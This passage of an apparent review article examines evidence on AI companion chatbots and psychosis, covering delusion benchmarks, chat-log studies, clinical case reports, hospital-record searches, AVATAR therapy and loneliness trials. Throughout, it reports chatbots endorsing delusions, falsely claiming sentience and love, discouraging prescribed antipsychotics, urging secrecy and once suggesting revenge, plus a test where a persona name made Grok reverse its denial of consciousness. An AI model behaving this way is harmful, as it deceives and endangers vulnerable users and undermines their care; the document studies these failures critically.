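GPT-5.0 had helped write the delusional conversation in September, but by December the same company's GPT-5.2 was resisting it, so models evidently don't have to behave like this. However, the team tested one delusion, mostly collected a single reply to each message, and used no system prompt, whereas a companion app would add one. Grok 4.1 Fast also came out three months after Hourican's night in the street, so the test is weak evidence about the exact model he used.

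### Newer models

By August 2026, *DelusionEval* (2026) had tested a later generation of models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4. Grok 4.20 endorsed delusions at a rate of 62.3%, compared with 32.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. Gemini's rate had fallen from 59.8% in the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 misrepresented themselves as sentient at rates of 66.2%, 50.2% and 27.3%, respectively. Each did so more often than it endorsed a delusion. So even a model that seldom agrees that the user is being watched still commonly claims to have an inner life, which makes its character's other claims seem like a person's testimony.

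*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), another August study, criticises the test with Lee for covering only five models, using a loosely controlled script and leaving out delusions about AI itself. The first two points are fair, although a looser script probably made Lee's conversation more natural. The third seems overstated, because Anima claims to be conscious in the full history, and one of the test messages asks the model to agree that it and Lee are the only conscious minds.

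Results also depend on what researchers count as delusional. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which tests models on simulated users, the raters' examples of delusional content include belief that the AI is sentient, spiritual grandiosity and "intense emotional attachment to the AI". But a user can be intensely attached to a companion without holding false beliefs about what it is.

### What real conversations contain

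Moore and colleagues, a team based mainly at Stanford, collected the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages and can show how a real delusional spiral unfolds, which simulated users can't. GPT-4o was the model for 81% of the messages where the researchers could identify one.

Several of these spirals began as fiction. One user was writing a screenplay, grew attached to a recurring character and asked the chatbot to play that character. The user fell in love with the chatbot after it wrote love letters. Another discussed science fiction until they believed that they were a character with supernatural powers and that others were watching them. A third wrote stories about the cosmos, had the chatbot play a prophet, and eventually identified it as one of the mystical beings in the texts. All these characters emerged from a general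 assistant during the writing, without any company having scripted them.

The team used a language model to label every message. It labeled 15.5% of user messages as delusional and 21.2% of chatbot messages as implying that the chatbot had feelings or consciousness. These figures may be too high. When the researchers checked 280 labels on randomly chosen messages, the model had marked 49 as matching a category, while most human raters would have marked only 25.

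Romance and claims of sentience tended to occur together. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. Conversations also went on more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. Affection may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to say "I love you".

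In one exchange, a chatbot went along with a man's belief that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend. When he said he would kill the people responsible, the chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and the paper gives two different figures for how often chatbots encouraged those thoughts, 33.3% in one place and 17% in another.

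*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), by much of the same team, compared two statistical models of conversations like these. In one, the user's delusional messages could influence the chatbot's later messages, but not the reverse. In the other, influence ran in both directions. The two-way model fitted far better, which suggests that the chatbots were not just echoing their users. But a better fit does not prove cause, since something outside the chat, such as a sleepless week, could affect what the user writes for days. Chatbots also endorsed delusions in a larger share of their messages than users did (28.6% against 15.3%), though chatbot messages may often be longer and so have more room for an endorsement.

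### The 414 cases

Many of the people in these studies and news reports come from the Human Line Project, which Etienne Brisson, a Canadian, set up after a relative went through an AI-related crisis. By the time of the BBC's report, the project had gathered 414 cases from 31 countries. Its support group had about 200 members in January 2026, according to Michigan Public.

These cases come from more than one country and involve more than one product, but they can't show how common such experiences are, because people report them voluntarily and nobody knows how many have not. News coverage also affects the count. James contacted the group after reading a newspaper article that mentioned it. Jim, whose crisis followed conversations with Grok, came across a story about Brisson, according to a case history on 1619 Education. Someone who still believes their companion is conscious has no reason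 to report a delusion, so the collection probably overrepresents people who recovered and blamed the chatbot. The BBC does not say whether a clinician examined each case.

The sources also overlap. Some of the BBC's interviewees had joined the group, and Moore and colleagues received some of their logs through the project. Adding the BBC's 14 people and the 19 chat logs to the 414 cases may therefore count some cases twice.

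Brisson told the BBC that the project had also heard from people who spiralled while using the newer models that did well in the test with Lee. Those reports are consistent with the test, since a safer model with hundreds of millions of users could still be involved in many cases.

### How agreement alone can mislead a careful person

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model of a user who updates every belief exactly as probability theory requires. Even this user could become confident in a falsehood by talking to a sycophantic chatbot.

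In an invented example, the woman who talks to Adrian thinks there is a 10% chance that her sister is plotting against her, which is odds of 1 to 9. Under Bayes' rule, she should multiply those odds by how much more likely each new piece of evidence is if the plot is real than if it isn't. Suppose an impartial source would send her a suspicious-looking fact two-thirds of the time if there were a plot and one-third of the time if there weren't. Each such fact then doubles her odds. Four of them raise the odds to 16 to 9, or 64%, and seven raise them to 128 to 9, or 93%.

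If Adrian picks facts because they suit her suspicion, he would have sent the same ones whether or not there was a plot, so they should not have affected her belief in one. Every fact may still be true. Her sister did ring their mother on Tuesday and did not mention it. Because true facts can mislead when they are selected this way, stopping a chatbot from making false claims did not remove the effect in the model by Chandra and colleagues.

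Warning users about sycophancy did not remove its effect either. Suppose the woman learns that Adrian may be a flatterer, and thinks he is equally likely to be impartial or to always support her suspicion. His first fact should then multiply the odds she gives her suspicion by 1.25 instead of 2, which is a smaller shift but still in the wrong direction. If he never disagreed, she would eventually suspect him, but a flatterer who sometimes disagrees is harder to detect.

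The proof concerns an imaginary user, so it shows that a spiral is possible but not how often one happens. It also explains only how a sycophantic chatbot might strengthen a suspicion that a user already has, whereas by the BBC's account, Ani was the one who told Hourican that xAI was watching. For this reason, Nicholls and colleagues score accepting a delusion separately from adding to it. They suggest that a model that adds a great deal might draw in people with none of the usual risk factors. They also found that outright flattery did not correlate with the other risky behaviours. Some of the most dangerous replies to Lee contained no praise.

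Some evidence suggests that giving a chatbot information about the user's state can help. *AI Psychosis* (2026) had GPT-5 imitate Reddit users in conversations with chatbots, and scored each message for language associated with delusion. Telling the chatbot the user's current score made such language increase less. As with Lee, these users were simulated, and an app would need a reliable way to calculate the score.

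### How much is due to the character?

A chatbot does not need a companion script to draw someone into a delusion. Taka, a neurologist in Japan whose name the BBC changed, began using ChatGPT in April 2025 to discuss his work. In logs that the BBC saw, ChatGPT called him a "revolutionary thinker" for his idea of a medical app. By June he believed that he could read minds. On a train he began to think there was a bomb in his backpack, and he says ChatGPT confirmed this and told him to leave it in a toilet at Tokyo Station. He did not share the log of that exchange, so his own account is the only evidence for it. Police found nothing. His delusions continued after he stopped using ChatGPT. He attacked his wife, police arrested him, and he spent two months in hospital.

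Court Watch's *The Rabbit Hole* reports a similar allegation that Gemini directed a man named Jonathan Gavalas to Miami's airport to intercept a truck that never came. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of GPT-4o and GPT-5, one rater recorded that, in ChatGPT, GPT-4o claimed to be conscious and told the user to "stay with me". Raters found GPT-5 more careful, but one noted that it redirected the user and reinforced the delusion in the same sentence.

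The choice of model evidently matters a lot. In the test with Lee, the five models received the same history and the same messages, with no companion script, and their average risk scores ranged from 0.12 to 1.91.

But many of these plain assistants took on a character during the conversations. GPT-5.0 became Anima, the screenwriter's assistant became a lover, and another user in the chat logs pasted a ritual message into new conversations to bring back a personality that was "mythic, poetic, sensuous, holy, and untamed". Lu and colleagues also found that emotional conversations could pull an assistant away from its default persona. A character may often be part of how a delusion develops, whether a company wrote it in advance or it emerged over several weeks of chat.

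Nicholls and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison in an informal check with Grok. When Lee declared his love with no history, Grok answered that it had no emotions or consciousness. The researchers then rewrote the message to call the model Anima and mention discoveries the two had shared, and it replied, "Anima here—your Anima, always". A name and a little backstory were enough to reverse the same model's answer. Other messages produced similar reversals, though the paper gives no count.

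A companion script could also draw someone into a delusion faster, since Ani was scripted to be in love from the first message. Hourican's break with reality took days, while Taka's took months. The difference fits this explanation, but the two men also differed in many other ways, including which company's model they used.

Ani's jealousy does not appear in the BBC's account of Hourican. Her kindness drew him in first, followed by her secrets and her need for protection. His case is therefore better evidence about characters who claim to be conscious and in danger than about volatile ones. xAI's conspiracist persona, scripted to be sincerely certain of its wild theories, may be more likely to draw a user into a delusion than a possessive boyfriend persona that claims only that role.

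A fixed character might even protect people. Nicholls and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 and Claude resisted Lee's story because training had given them a stable persona, so they did not take their role from the conversation. A companion could perhaps have a name, a history and interests, and still consistently maintain that it is software. Lee's conversation, the test messages and Ani's leaked prompt are all public, so anyone with access to the models could repeat the test with Ani's prompt, a calmer companion's prompt and no prompt, without putting vulnerable users at risk.

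## What does clinical evidence show about psychosis and chatbots?

Psychiatrists have begun to publish reports on patients whose psychosis involved a chatbot. Doctors can examine a patient, order blood tests and question the family, which journalists and researchers reading chat logs usually can't do. Three of these reports show how hard it is to tell what the chatbot contributed, even with a full medical history. None of the three establishes that the patient was talking to a scripted character.

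### A treatment that seemed to be failing

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media contained coded messages guiding him on a "mission". He avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages. Doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed paliperidone, an antipsychotic, but after six weeks he had improved little. His parents said he had become secretive, and he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot.

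He confided in a peer-support worker. He called the chatbot Noah and described it as "the only person that understands me". When he had doubts about his medication, the chatbot agreed that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. The drug may have seemed to fail because he wasn't taking it properly.

The team switched him to a long-acting injection so that he had no daily dose to skip. They told him they were concerned that Noah's advice had put his health at risk, but did not argue about whether Noah was right. He agreed to delete his chat history, turn off the chatbot's memory and use it only for brief supervised tasks. He also joined an in-person group for people with social anxiety. Over about three months his delusions weakened, and he became disappointed in Noah for misleading him.

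The chatbot, Noah, probably did not start this illness, because the heavy use seems to have come after the delusions. It may have undermined the treatment, although people with psychosis often stop medication without encouragement. The patient's recovery doesn't show whether the chatbot had an effect, since the team changed the drug and the chatbot use at the same time. The report doesn't identify the product or mention a character script, so Noah could have been a companion persona or a general assistant that the patient had named.

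### A manic episode after taking drugs

Mania is a state of abnormally high mood and energy, often with racing thoughts and very little sleep. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected. About a week before he came to hospital, he took roughly ten grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms, plus liquid psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He then slept a total of about five hours over six nights.

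He had also been talking to ChatGPT (GPT-4o), and he gave the doctors a transcript. When he asked whether his clarity was comparable to an AI's, it replied, "Together, we're borderline cosmic." He also asked what mania was, a question that might have helped him recognise his illness. ChatGPT said that mania usually involves a loss of insight, then treated his question as a sign that he still had some.

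ChatGPT also gave him some sensible advice, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan. But it discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed. He refused the drug and told staff that a chatbot's advice had influenced him.

Doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act. On the ward he agreed to take olanzapine, and his care plan included "no ChatGPT". Over two weeks his sleep returned to normal and his grandiose ideas faded. He later stopped olanzapine during a voluntary stay at another hospital and still recovered.

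Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause and say they can't determine whether the chatbot contributed. There is better evidence that it affected his treatment, because the transcript contains the advice and he cited a chatbot's advice when he refused the medication. The transcript shows no companion script or request for flattery, though he could have made one in another chat. He later gave the same prompt to a different model, which suggested he speak to a doctor.

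### A thirteen-year-old with thousands of messages

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes the youngest patient. Her parents took her to hospital after a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia, intermittent confusion and bizarre behaviour. She had delusions of grandeur, believed other people could hear her thoughts, and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians.

When her parents confiscated her phone, they found thousands of messages to a chatbot from the previous three months. The chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings. When she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She later said she would stay up for five hours at night talking to it, and that it was "like a replacement friend".

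Her manic symptoms cleared within three weeks of treatment with olanzapine and a short course of sedatives. She had a depressive episode about two months after she first came to hospital. Her final diagnosis was bipolar affective disorder, which involves episodes of mania and usually depression.

That diagnosis makes it much less likely that the chatbot alone caused her illness. Bipolar disorder runs in families and often first appears in adolescence. She had a family history of mood disorder and had already experienced depressive symptoms and suicidal thoughts, so she might have become manic that year without using a chatbot.

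The chatbot could still have affected when the first episode began. Lost sleep can trigger mania, and talking for five hours a night leaves much less time for sleep. But early mania could also have kept her awake and made her more talkative. She had also been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks, probably had a viral infection, and was under pressure at school. The chatbot may have shaped her beliefs too, since it had discussed ancestral practices with her before she heard her ancestors speak, though she raised the subject. Aquilina does not name the product or say whether it was playing a character.

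### Why "AI psychosis" is not a diagnosis

The three patients' doctors diagnosed first-episode psychosis, a substance-induced manic episode and bipolar disorder, which call for different long-term care. A news report might describe all three patients as having "AI psychosis". A useful diagnosis groups people whose illnesses have similar symptoms, follow a similar course or respond to similar treatment, and nobody has shown that people whose delusions involve chatbots form such a group.

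Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, suggest that the label covers at least four conditions. Some people have a psychotic illness, and AI supplies only its theme. Some are vulnerable, and stress related to AI brings on an episode. Some have a mood disorder with delusions about AI. Others hold an odd belief that a chatbot has strengthened but that falls short of psychosis. They say existing reports aren't enough to distinguish these conditions reliably.

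The rival causal accounts differ in what they imply would have happened without the chatbot.

| The chatbot's role | Without the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Cause | The person would probably have stayed well |
| Trigger | A predisposed person would have fallen ill later, or perhaps never |
| Amplifier | The person would have been ill, but less severely or for less time |
| Subject matter | The person would have been just as ill, with delusions about something else |

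John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, and two colleagues proposed a similar scheme. Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) includes his explanation of it. The "catalyst" role covers both cause and trigger, and in the "object" role the chatbot is the subject of a delusion. The scheme also includes a "co-author" role, in which a chatbot helps develop a story that leads to risky acts, as Torous believes happened with the Windsor Castle intruder.

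The argument that a chatbot helped cause a patient's psychosis is strongest when the patient had no obvious vulnerability. A Danish man in his twenties had no personal or family history of mental illness and used no drugs. He uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the following weeks, he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT encouraged these beliefs and urged him to keep them from people who did not understand him. He and his psychiatrist think ChatGPT helped cause his illness. But he was also finishing a thesis while both his parents were seriously ill, and a first manic episode can occur in someone with no known risk.

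*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) describes a 30-year-old software developer who felt neglected in her marriage and began confiding in a chatbot, eventually for several hours a day. Its replies so closely matched what she wished her husband would say that she became convinced he was secretly writing them. Nothing in the report suggests that the chatbot gave her this idea, so it seems to have been the subject of her delusion rather than its source. The late nights may still have helped make her ill, which would make the chatbot one of the triggers as well. Treuer and Incze also point out that heavy use may itself be an early sign of psychosis.

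The commentary *AI psychosis is not a new threat* notes that the content of delusions follows the surrounding culture. This explains why people now have delusions about chatbots, as others did about radios, but it doesn't show whether chatbots also make delusions worse.

The case report *You're Not Crazy* describes a 26-year-old American woman with psychosis who believed she could communicate with her dead brother. She recovered, but her psychosis returned three months later, after she had stopped her antipsychotic, restarted prescription stimulants and continued long chatbot sessions. The relapse is not strong evidence that the chatbot caused her psychosis, because stopping an antipsychotic and taking stimulants can each bring psychosis back.

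### What psychiatric records add

After reading about AI psychosis in the news, Torous expected a wave of patients that never came. He thinks chatbots very rarely trigger psychosis and more often worsen existing delusions or become the subject of them. His impression comes from clinics where patients may not mention a chatbot and staff may not ask. The Danish man did tell emergency staff that some of his ideas had come from ChatGPT, but they did not follow up.

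Researchers have searched psychiatric records in Denmark and Tennessee for cases involving chatbots. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of nearly 54,000 patients' records for terms such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of these patients, and delusions were the most common problem, with 11 cases. The researchers also found 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or ease loneliness.

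Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, calls the 38 cases the tip of the iceberg and considers chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. He could be right that there are many more cases, since staff did not systematically ask about chatbots, but the records are not enough to estimate how many. His team acknowledges that the records also don't prove the chatbots caused the harm.

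*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched records from December 2022 to April 2026 for 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. It identified 73 patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI in a relevant way. Chatbot use had apparently made the psychosis worse in 28 of them. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used AI for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes.

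Among the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened, 61% were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of those who used AI for ordinary purposes and 29% of those who only had delusions about it. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. Another possible reason is that doctors ask more questions and write longer notes during a first episode, and so record more about chatbots.

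The raters classed the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 of the 28 cases, as the object of the delusion in six and as a catalyst in three, while one case fitted none of the categories. Although most of these patients were in their first psychotic episode, 25 of the 28 had a history of psychiatric medication, so few had been entirely well. This supports Torous's view that chatbots more often worsen an illness than start one. But the raters judged the chatbot's role from clinical notes, and the categories have not been clinically validated.

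Of the 28 cases, 24 date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. That fits other evidence that the model was sycophantic, but more than half the study period came after its release, and chatbot use and doctors' awareness were growing. In 15 cases, the chatbot was identified in the notes as ChatGPT. Bergson and colleagues do not report how many patients, if any, were talking to a scripted companion.

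The 28 patients make up 0.013% of everyone in the search. The proportion was similarly small in the Danish hospital system, where the 11 patients with delusions were 0.02% of everyone in that search. Both figures measure how often staff wrote about the problem, which may have occurred much more often.

Bergson and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison, but all three of their groups already had a psychotic disorder. Their study can suggest which patients have bad experiences with chatbots, but not whether chatbot users are more likely to become psychotic than similar people who don't use them. No published study seems to have made that comparison. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) examines how psychosis risk is related to AI use, but its single survey can't show whether the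 risk or the AI use came first.

Hamilton Morrin, who also co-wrote the report on the manic episode, led a 2026 review of psychosis and chatbots in *The Lancet Psychiatry*. Rachel Sim reports its conclusion that chatbots may offer companionship and useful dialogue but can also exacerbate psychotic symptoms. The review uses the narrower term "AI-associated delusions", which fits the evidence better because most reported cases involve delusions without hallucinations. Scientific American reports that an earlier version of the research examined 17 cases from the media. Press reports are a good source of hypotheses but can't establish causes, because they often omit details such as family history. Tong and colleagues drew their list of common delusional themes from the same collection, so their agreement with Morrin is not independent confirmation.

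### OpenAI's 0.07%

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the most widely quoted number, an estimate that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania". Shah and Morrin put that at 560,000 people a week.

The 0.07% figure is based on signs in users' messages, not diagnoses. It includes people whom ChatGPT may have calmed down or directed to a doctor, and people whose illness had nothing to do with ChatGPT, so it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT harms users.

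OpenAI warns that its system has to accept some false positives, and with rare events these can outnumber the real cases. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 out of a million users are in a psychotic or manic crisis, and a detector catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else, or about 600 people. It would flag 690 people, or 0.07% of users, but only about one in eight of them would be in crisis. The true number could also be higher than OpenAI's estimate, because many people in crisis don't type anything that reveals it.

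The estimate also has no comparison group. Far more than 0.07% of adults have schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and many of them presumably use ChatGPT, so some would show symptoms in their messages even if chatbots had no effect on mental health. To learn whether ChatGPT makes these symptoms more common, researchers would need to know how often they occur in similar people who don't use it.

Bergson and colleagues' 0.013% measures something different from OpenAI's figures, although they say it "converges" with them. OpenAI estimated how many users show possible symptoms in one week, whereas the Vanderbilt team counted, over more than three years, mental health patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. OpenAI's estimate also covers ChatGPT, so it is not direct evidence about companion apps.

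### A hostile character in the hands of a therapist

Many people with schizophrenia hear voices that insult or threaten them, and medication does not always stop the voices. In AVATAR therapy, which Julian Leff invented in 2008, the patient creates a digital face and voice for their persecutor, and a therapist speaks as that character. *AVATAR therapy for auditory verbal hallucinations in people with psychosis* (Craig, Rus-Calafell and colleagues, 2018) reports the first full-scale trial.

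At first the avatar repeats the abuse the patient hears. The therapist, who can switch between the avatar's voice and their own, encourages the patient to answer back. As the patient becomes more assertive, the therapist makes the avatar less hostile and domineering. According to *Optimising AVATAR therapy for people who hear distressing voices*, the therapy's first full trial found that at 12 weeks it had reduced how often patients heard voices, and the distress the voices caused, more than supportive counselling had.

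*Digital AVATAR therapy for distressing voices in psychosis* (Garety, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger trial of the therapy. The researchers randomly assigned 345 people with psychosis at four British sites to usual care alone, or to usual care with either six or twelve sessions of AVATAR therapy. The longer version also explored how the voices related to the patient's life history. The staff who assessed the results did not know which treatment each patient had received, though the patients did.

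The table shows how much lower each therapy group scored than people who received only usual care. An asterisk marks differences that met the trial's threshold for statistical significance.

| Outcome | 16 weeks | 28 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Distress (0–20), six sessions | 1.05* | 0.62 |
| Distress (0–20), twelve sessions | 1.60* | 1.06 |
| Frequency (0–12), six sessions | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Frequency (0–12), twelve sessions | 0.62* | 0.89* |

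Both versions reduced distress by the end of treatment, but by 28 weeks the difference from the comparison group was smaller and no longer statistically clear. The twelve-session group still heard voices less often at 28 weeks and also had fewer or less distressing delusions. Average distress started at nearly 16 out of 20, so an extra improvement of 1.6 points is worthwhile but leaves most patients with a serious problem. Because the comparison group received no additional therapy, some of the benefit may have come from the therapist's time and attention.

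Opper, Henges and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Visual Assisted Therapy Aid for Refractory Auditory Hallucinations (AVATAR) therapy*, combined eight trials with 978 participants. The therapy reduced the severity of voices by 0.40 standard deviations at the end of treatment and by 0.25 at follow-ups of about three months, both fairly small effects. In an earlier analysis, *AVATAR therapy for medication-resistant auditory hallucination in patients with psychosis*, the benefit also lasted to three months, but it grew slightly after treatment ended instead of shrinking. Only one trial in the 2026 review followed patients for longer, and it found no clear benefit at 24 or 52 weeks.

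The therapy seems reasonably safe under trial conditions. In the trial by Garety and colleagues, an independent committee judged that none of the 58 serious adverse events was definitely related to the therapy, though six possibly were. About half of the events, including two deaths, occurred in the twelve-session group. The committee considered both deaths unrelated to the therapy. The researchers think that more contact with therapists led to more reports of events.

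### What separates the avatar from Adrian

People with psychosis can apparently benefit from talking to a character who insults them. Hostile words are therefore not always harmful, and their effect depends a lot on who controls the character and what happens when the patient responds.

In AVATAR therapy, the patient practises refusing, and the therapist works towards having the character back down when the patient stands up to it. Adrian's replies follow no such plan, so the woman may learn to placate him instead.

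In AVATAR therapy, the therapist can also stop speaking as the avatar as soon as the patient seems frightened, whereas a companion app has to detect the danger from text and then break character. The patient knows that the therapist is in the conversation, but Hourican had no one else there to contradict Ani when it told him that the threat to his life was real.

The avatar represents a voice that the patient already hears, whereas a volatile companion may introduce a new character for the user to fear. Patients also spent little time with the avatar. Sessions lasted about 65 minutes, but only about ten were conversation with it, so six sessions added up to about an hour with the hostile character. The 13-year-old girl could spend five hours with her chatbot in one night.

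Garety and colleagues also excluded people who were in an acute mental health crisis or lacked the capacity to consent, and everyone in the trial was under the care of a specialist team. The man with drug-induced mania and the 13-year-old girl could not have joined while they were acutely ill, and the girl was also too young. Either of them might be able to use a companion app in that state, at any hour.

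The trials tested the therapy as a whole, so they can't show which of these conditions matters most. In one trial in Opper's review, the therapist and patient both talked to a pre-programmed avatar, which suggests that a therapist may not have to voice everything the avatar says. However, that trial had a high risk of bias, and the therapist was still present. Garety and colleagues describe plans for AI avatars that could conduct the dialogues themselves. A trial comparing these avatars with and without a therapist in the conversation would show how much the therapist's presence contributes.

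## Do companions ease isolation or deepen it, and when does use become dependence?

Most people who talk to a companion will never become psychotic, but a more ordinary worry is that it will leave them lonelier or that they will come to need it. Experiments suggest that a companion can relieve loneliness for an evening, but none has shown that the relief lasts a year. People who use chatbots mainly for company tend to be worse off than people who use them for other things.

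### What the experiments found

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) tested short-term relief by giving people 15 minutes with a chatbot. Three other teams ran trials lasting weeks. Fang and colleagues, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, varied how emotionally engaging ChatGPT's voice was. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano of Princeton University compared using a companion with playing word games. Hannah Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with its user.

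| Experiment | People | Length | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 227 | 15 minutes | A stranger, YouTube or doing nothing | Loneliness fell about as much as after talking to a stranger |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 21 days | Word games | No significant overall effect on social health or relationships |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 28 days | Text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, all from ChatGPT | Slightly less loneliness and less socialising overall, with worse outcomes among heavier users |
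| Kirk and colleagues | 3,532 | Up to a month | Models that sought a relationship more or less strongly | More attachment, but no measurable benefit to psychological or social health |

The companion in the 15-minute experiment was called Jessie, like the one in the later farewell experiments, and ran on an early OpenAI model in April 2023. The researchers told it to be creative and very talkative. Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

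| Fifteen minutes spent | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to Jessie | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to Jessie, believing she was human | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to a stranger online | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| On YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing, alone | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Talking to Jessie, the AI companion, and talking to a stranger each lowered loneliness by about seven points. Those groups had only 54 and 46 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between them. YouTube lowered loneliness by about three points, which could have been chance. Sitting alone without a phone for 15 minutes made people lonelier, so almost any activity would seem helpful by comparison.

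De Freitas and colleagues recruited 601 people but analysed only 227. Most of the others failed a confusing question about what the researchers had asked them, or correctly guessed that the "human" they were talking to was a chatbot. The results held when the researchers included the people who had failed the question. The relief therefore seems real, but the human in this comparison was a stranger, another paid participant chatting by text, and an old friend might have provided more relief.

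In a second experiment, people talked to a companion every day for a week and felt less lonely after each conversation. But the relief did not build up from day to day, according to De Freitas, who calls it "acute rather than durable" in his 2026 review of the field. He also describes a trial in which texting daily with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than texting daily with a supportive chatbot. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage. It is also unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

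The most encouraging longer trial in the same review lasted six weeks. College students with a wellness companion reported better well-being and less loneliness than students without one, and felt more connected to their university. That companion was built to support students' lives outside the app, so the trial is weak evidence about the effects of Adrian, who is scripted to hold a grudge against the woman's sister.

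Guingrich and Graziano's participants spent about ten minutes a day for three weeks either with a companion or on word games. On average, the companion made no clear difference to their social lives. But those who saw it as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships with other people. They also tended to want more social connection to begin with, so their answers may partly reflect what they hoped the companion would do.

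In the four-week ChatGPT trial, average loneliness fell slightly, but so did time spent socialising. The trial can't show that ChatGPT caused either change, because Fang and colleagues had no group that went without it, and a holiday or a change of season could have produced both. Zhao and colleagues did include such a comparison and found, as their paper's title puts it, that "AI deactivation reduces loneliness and increases social interaction".

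People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the four-week trial, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so time spent was not randomised. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have talked to ChatGPT more because she was miserable.

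Participants also spent little time on the task. The researchers asked for at least five minutes a day, and the average was 5.3. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, while Adam Hourican spent up to five hours a day with Ani. About 70% of the participants had never used a companion chatbot. The trial is therefore better evidence about ordinary people doing a short daily task than about people in love with a character.

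### Benefits that users report

Users often say that companions help them. De Freitas and colleagues found that 19.5% of Replika's app-store reviews mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's, and the Replika reviews that mentioned it had higher ratings (4.7 stars against 4.0). One person wrote after a break-up that Replika listened when nobody else was there to talk to. The difference between the two products is too large to ignore, although people who feel worse may delete an app without reviewing it.

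The most serious benefit is suicide prevention. In a survey cited by De Freitas, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped stop them from killing themselves. If even a fraction of them are right, anyone proposing to ban companions has to take that into account. But the figure has no comparison group, and it can't be weighed against the harms because a survey of current users misses people who died or who left the app in a worse state.

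*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2026) found signs of both better and worse mental health in people's social media posts after they began using companions. They wrote more about other people and expressed grief more openly, which might be healthy, but they also used more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. In 18 interviews, users described emotional validation and a chance to rehearse social situations, but also over-reliance and withdrawal. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, warns in Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* that users shouldn't assume that what feels good now will help them in the long term.

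The same person can also report both a benefit and a problem. One user in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* posted about being unable to stop using a "comfort bot" that they said had helped them work through trauma and seek medical help.

### Company, confession and small social networks

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, examined who seeks company from chatbots and how these people are doing. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026. They surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated their chats. They measured well-being with six questions on life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging.

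When asked their main reason for using chatbots, 11.8% of participants said companionship. But 51% described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "partner", and nearly everyone who donated chats had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship. Asking people why they use a companion app is evidently a poor way to find out how they use it.

Heavier use went with higher well-being overall. The researchers' measure of intensity included attitudes such as pride in using chatbots, as well as frequency of use. People tend to enjoy what they are proud of, so the result is less surprising than it sounds. Among users with the same intensity, those who came mainly for companionship had lower well-being. This was true whether the researchers identified these users by a survey question, their own descriptions or their chats.

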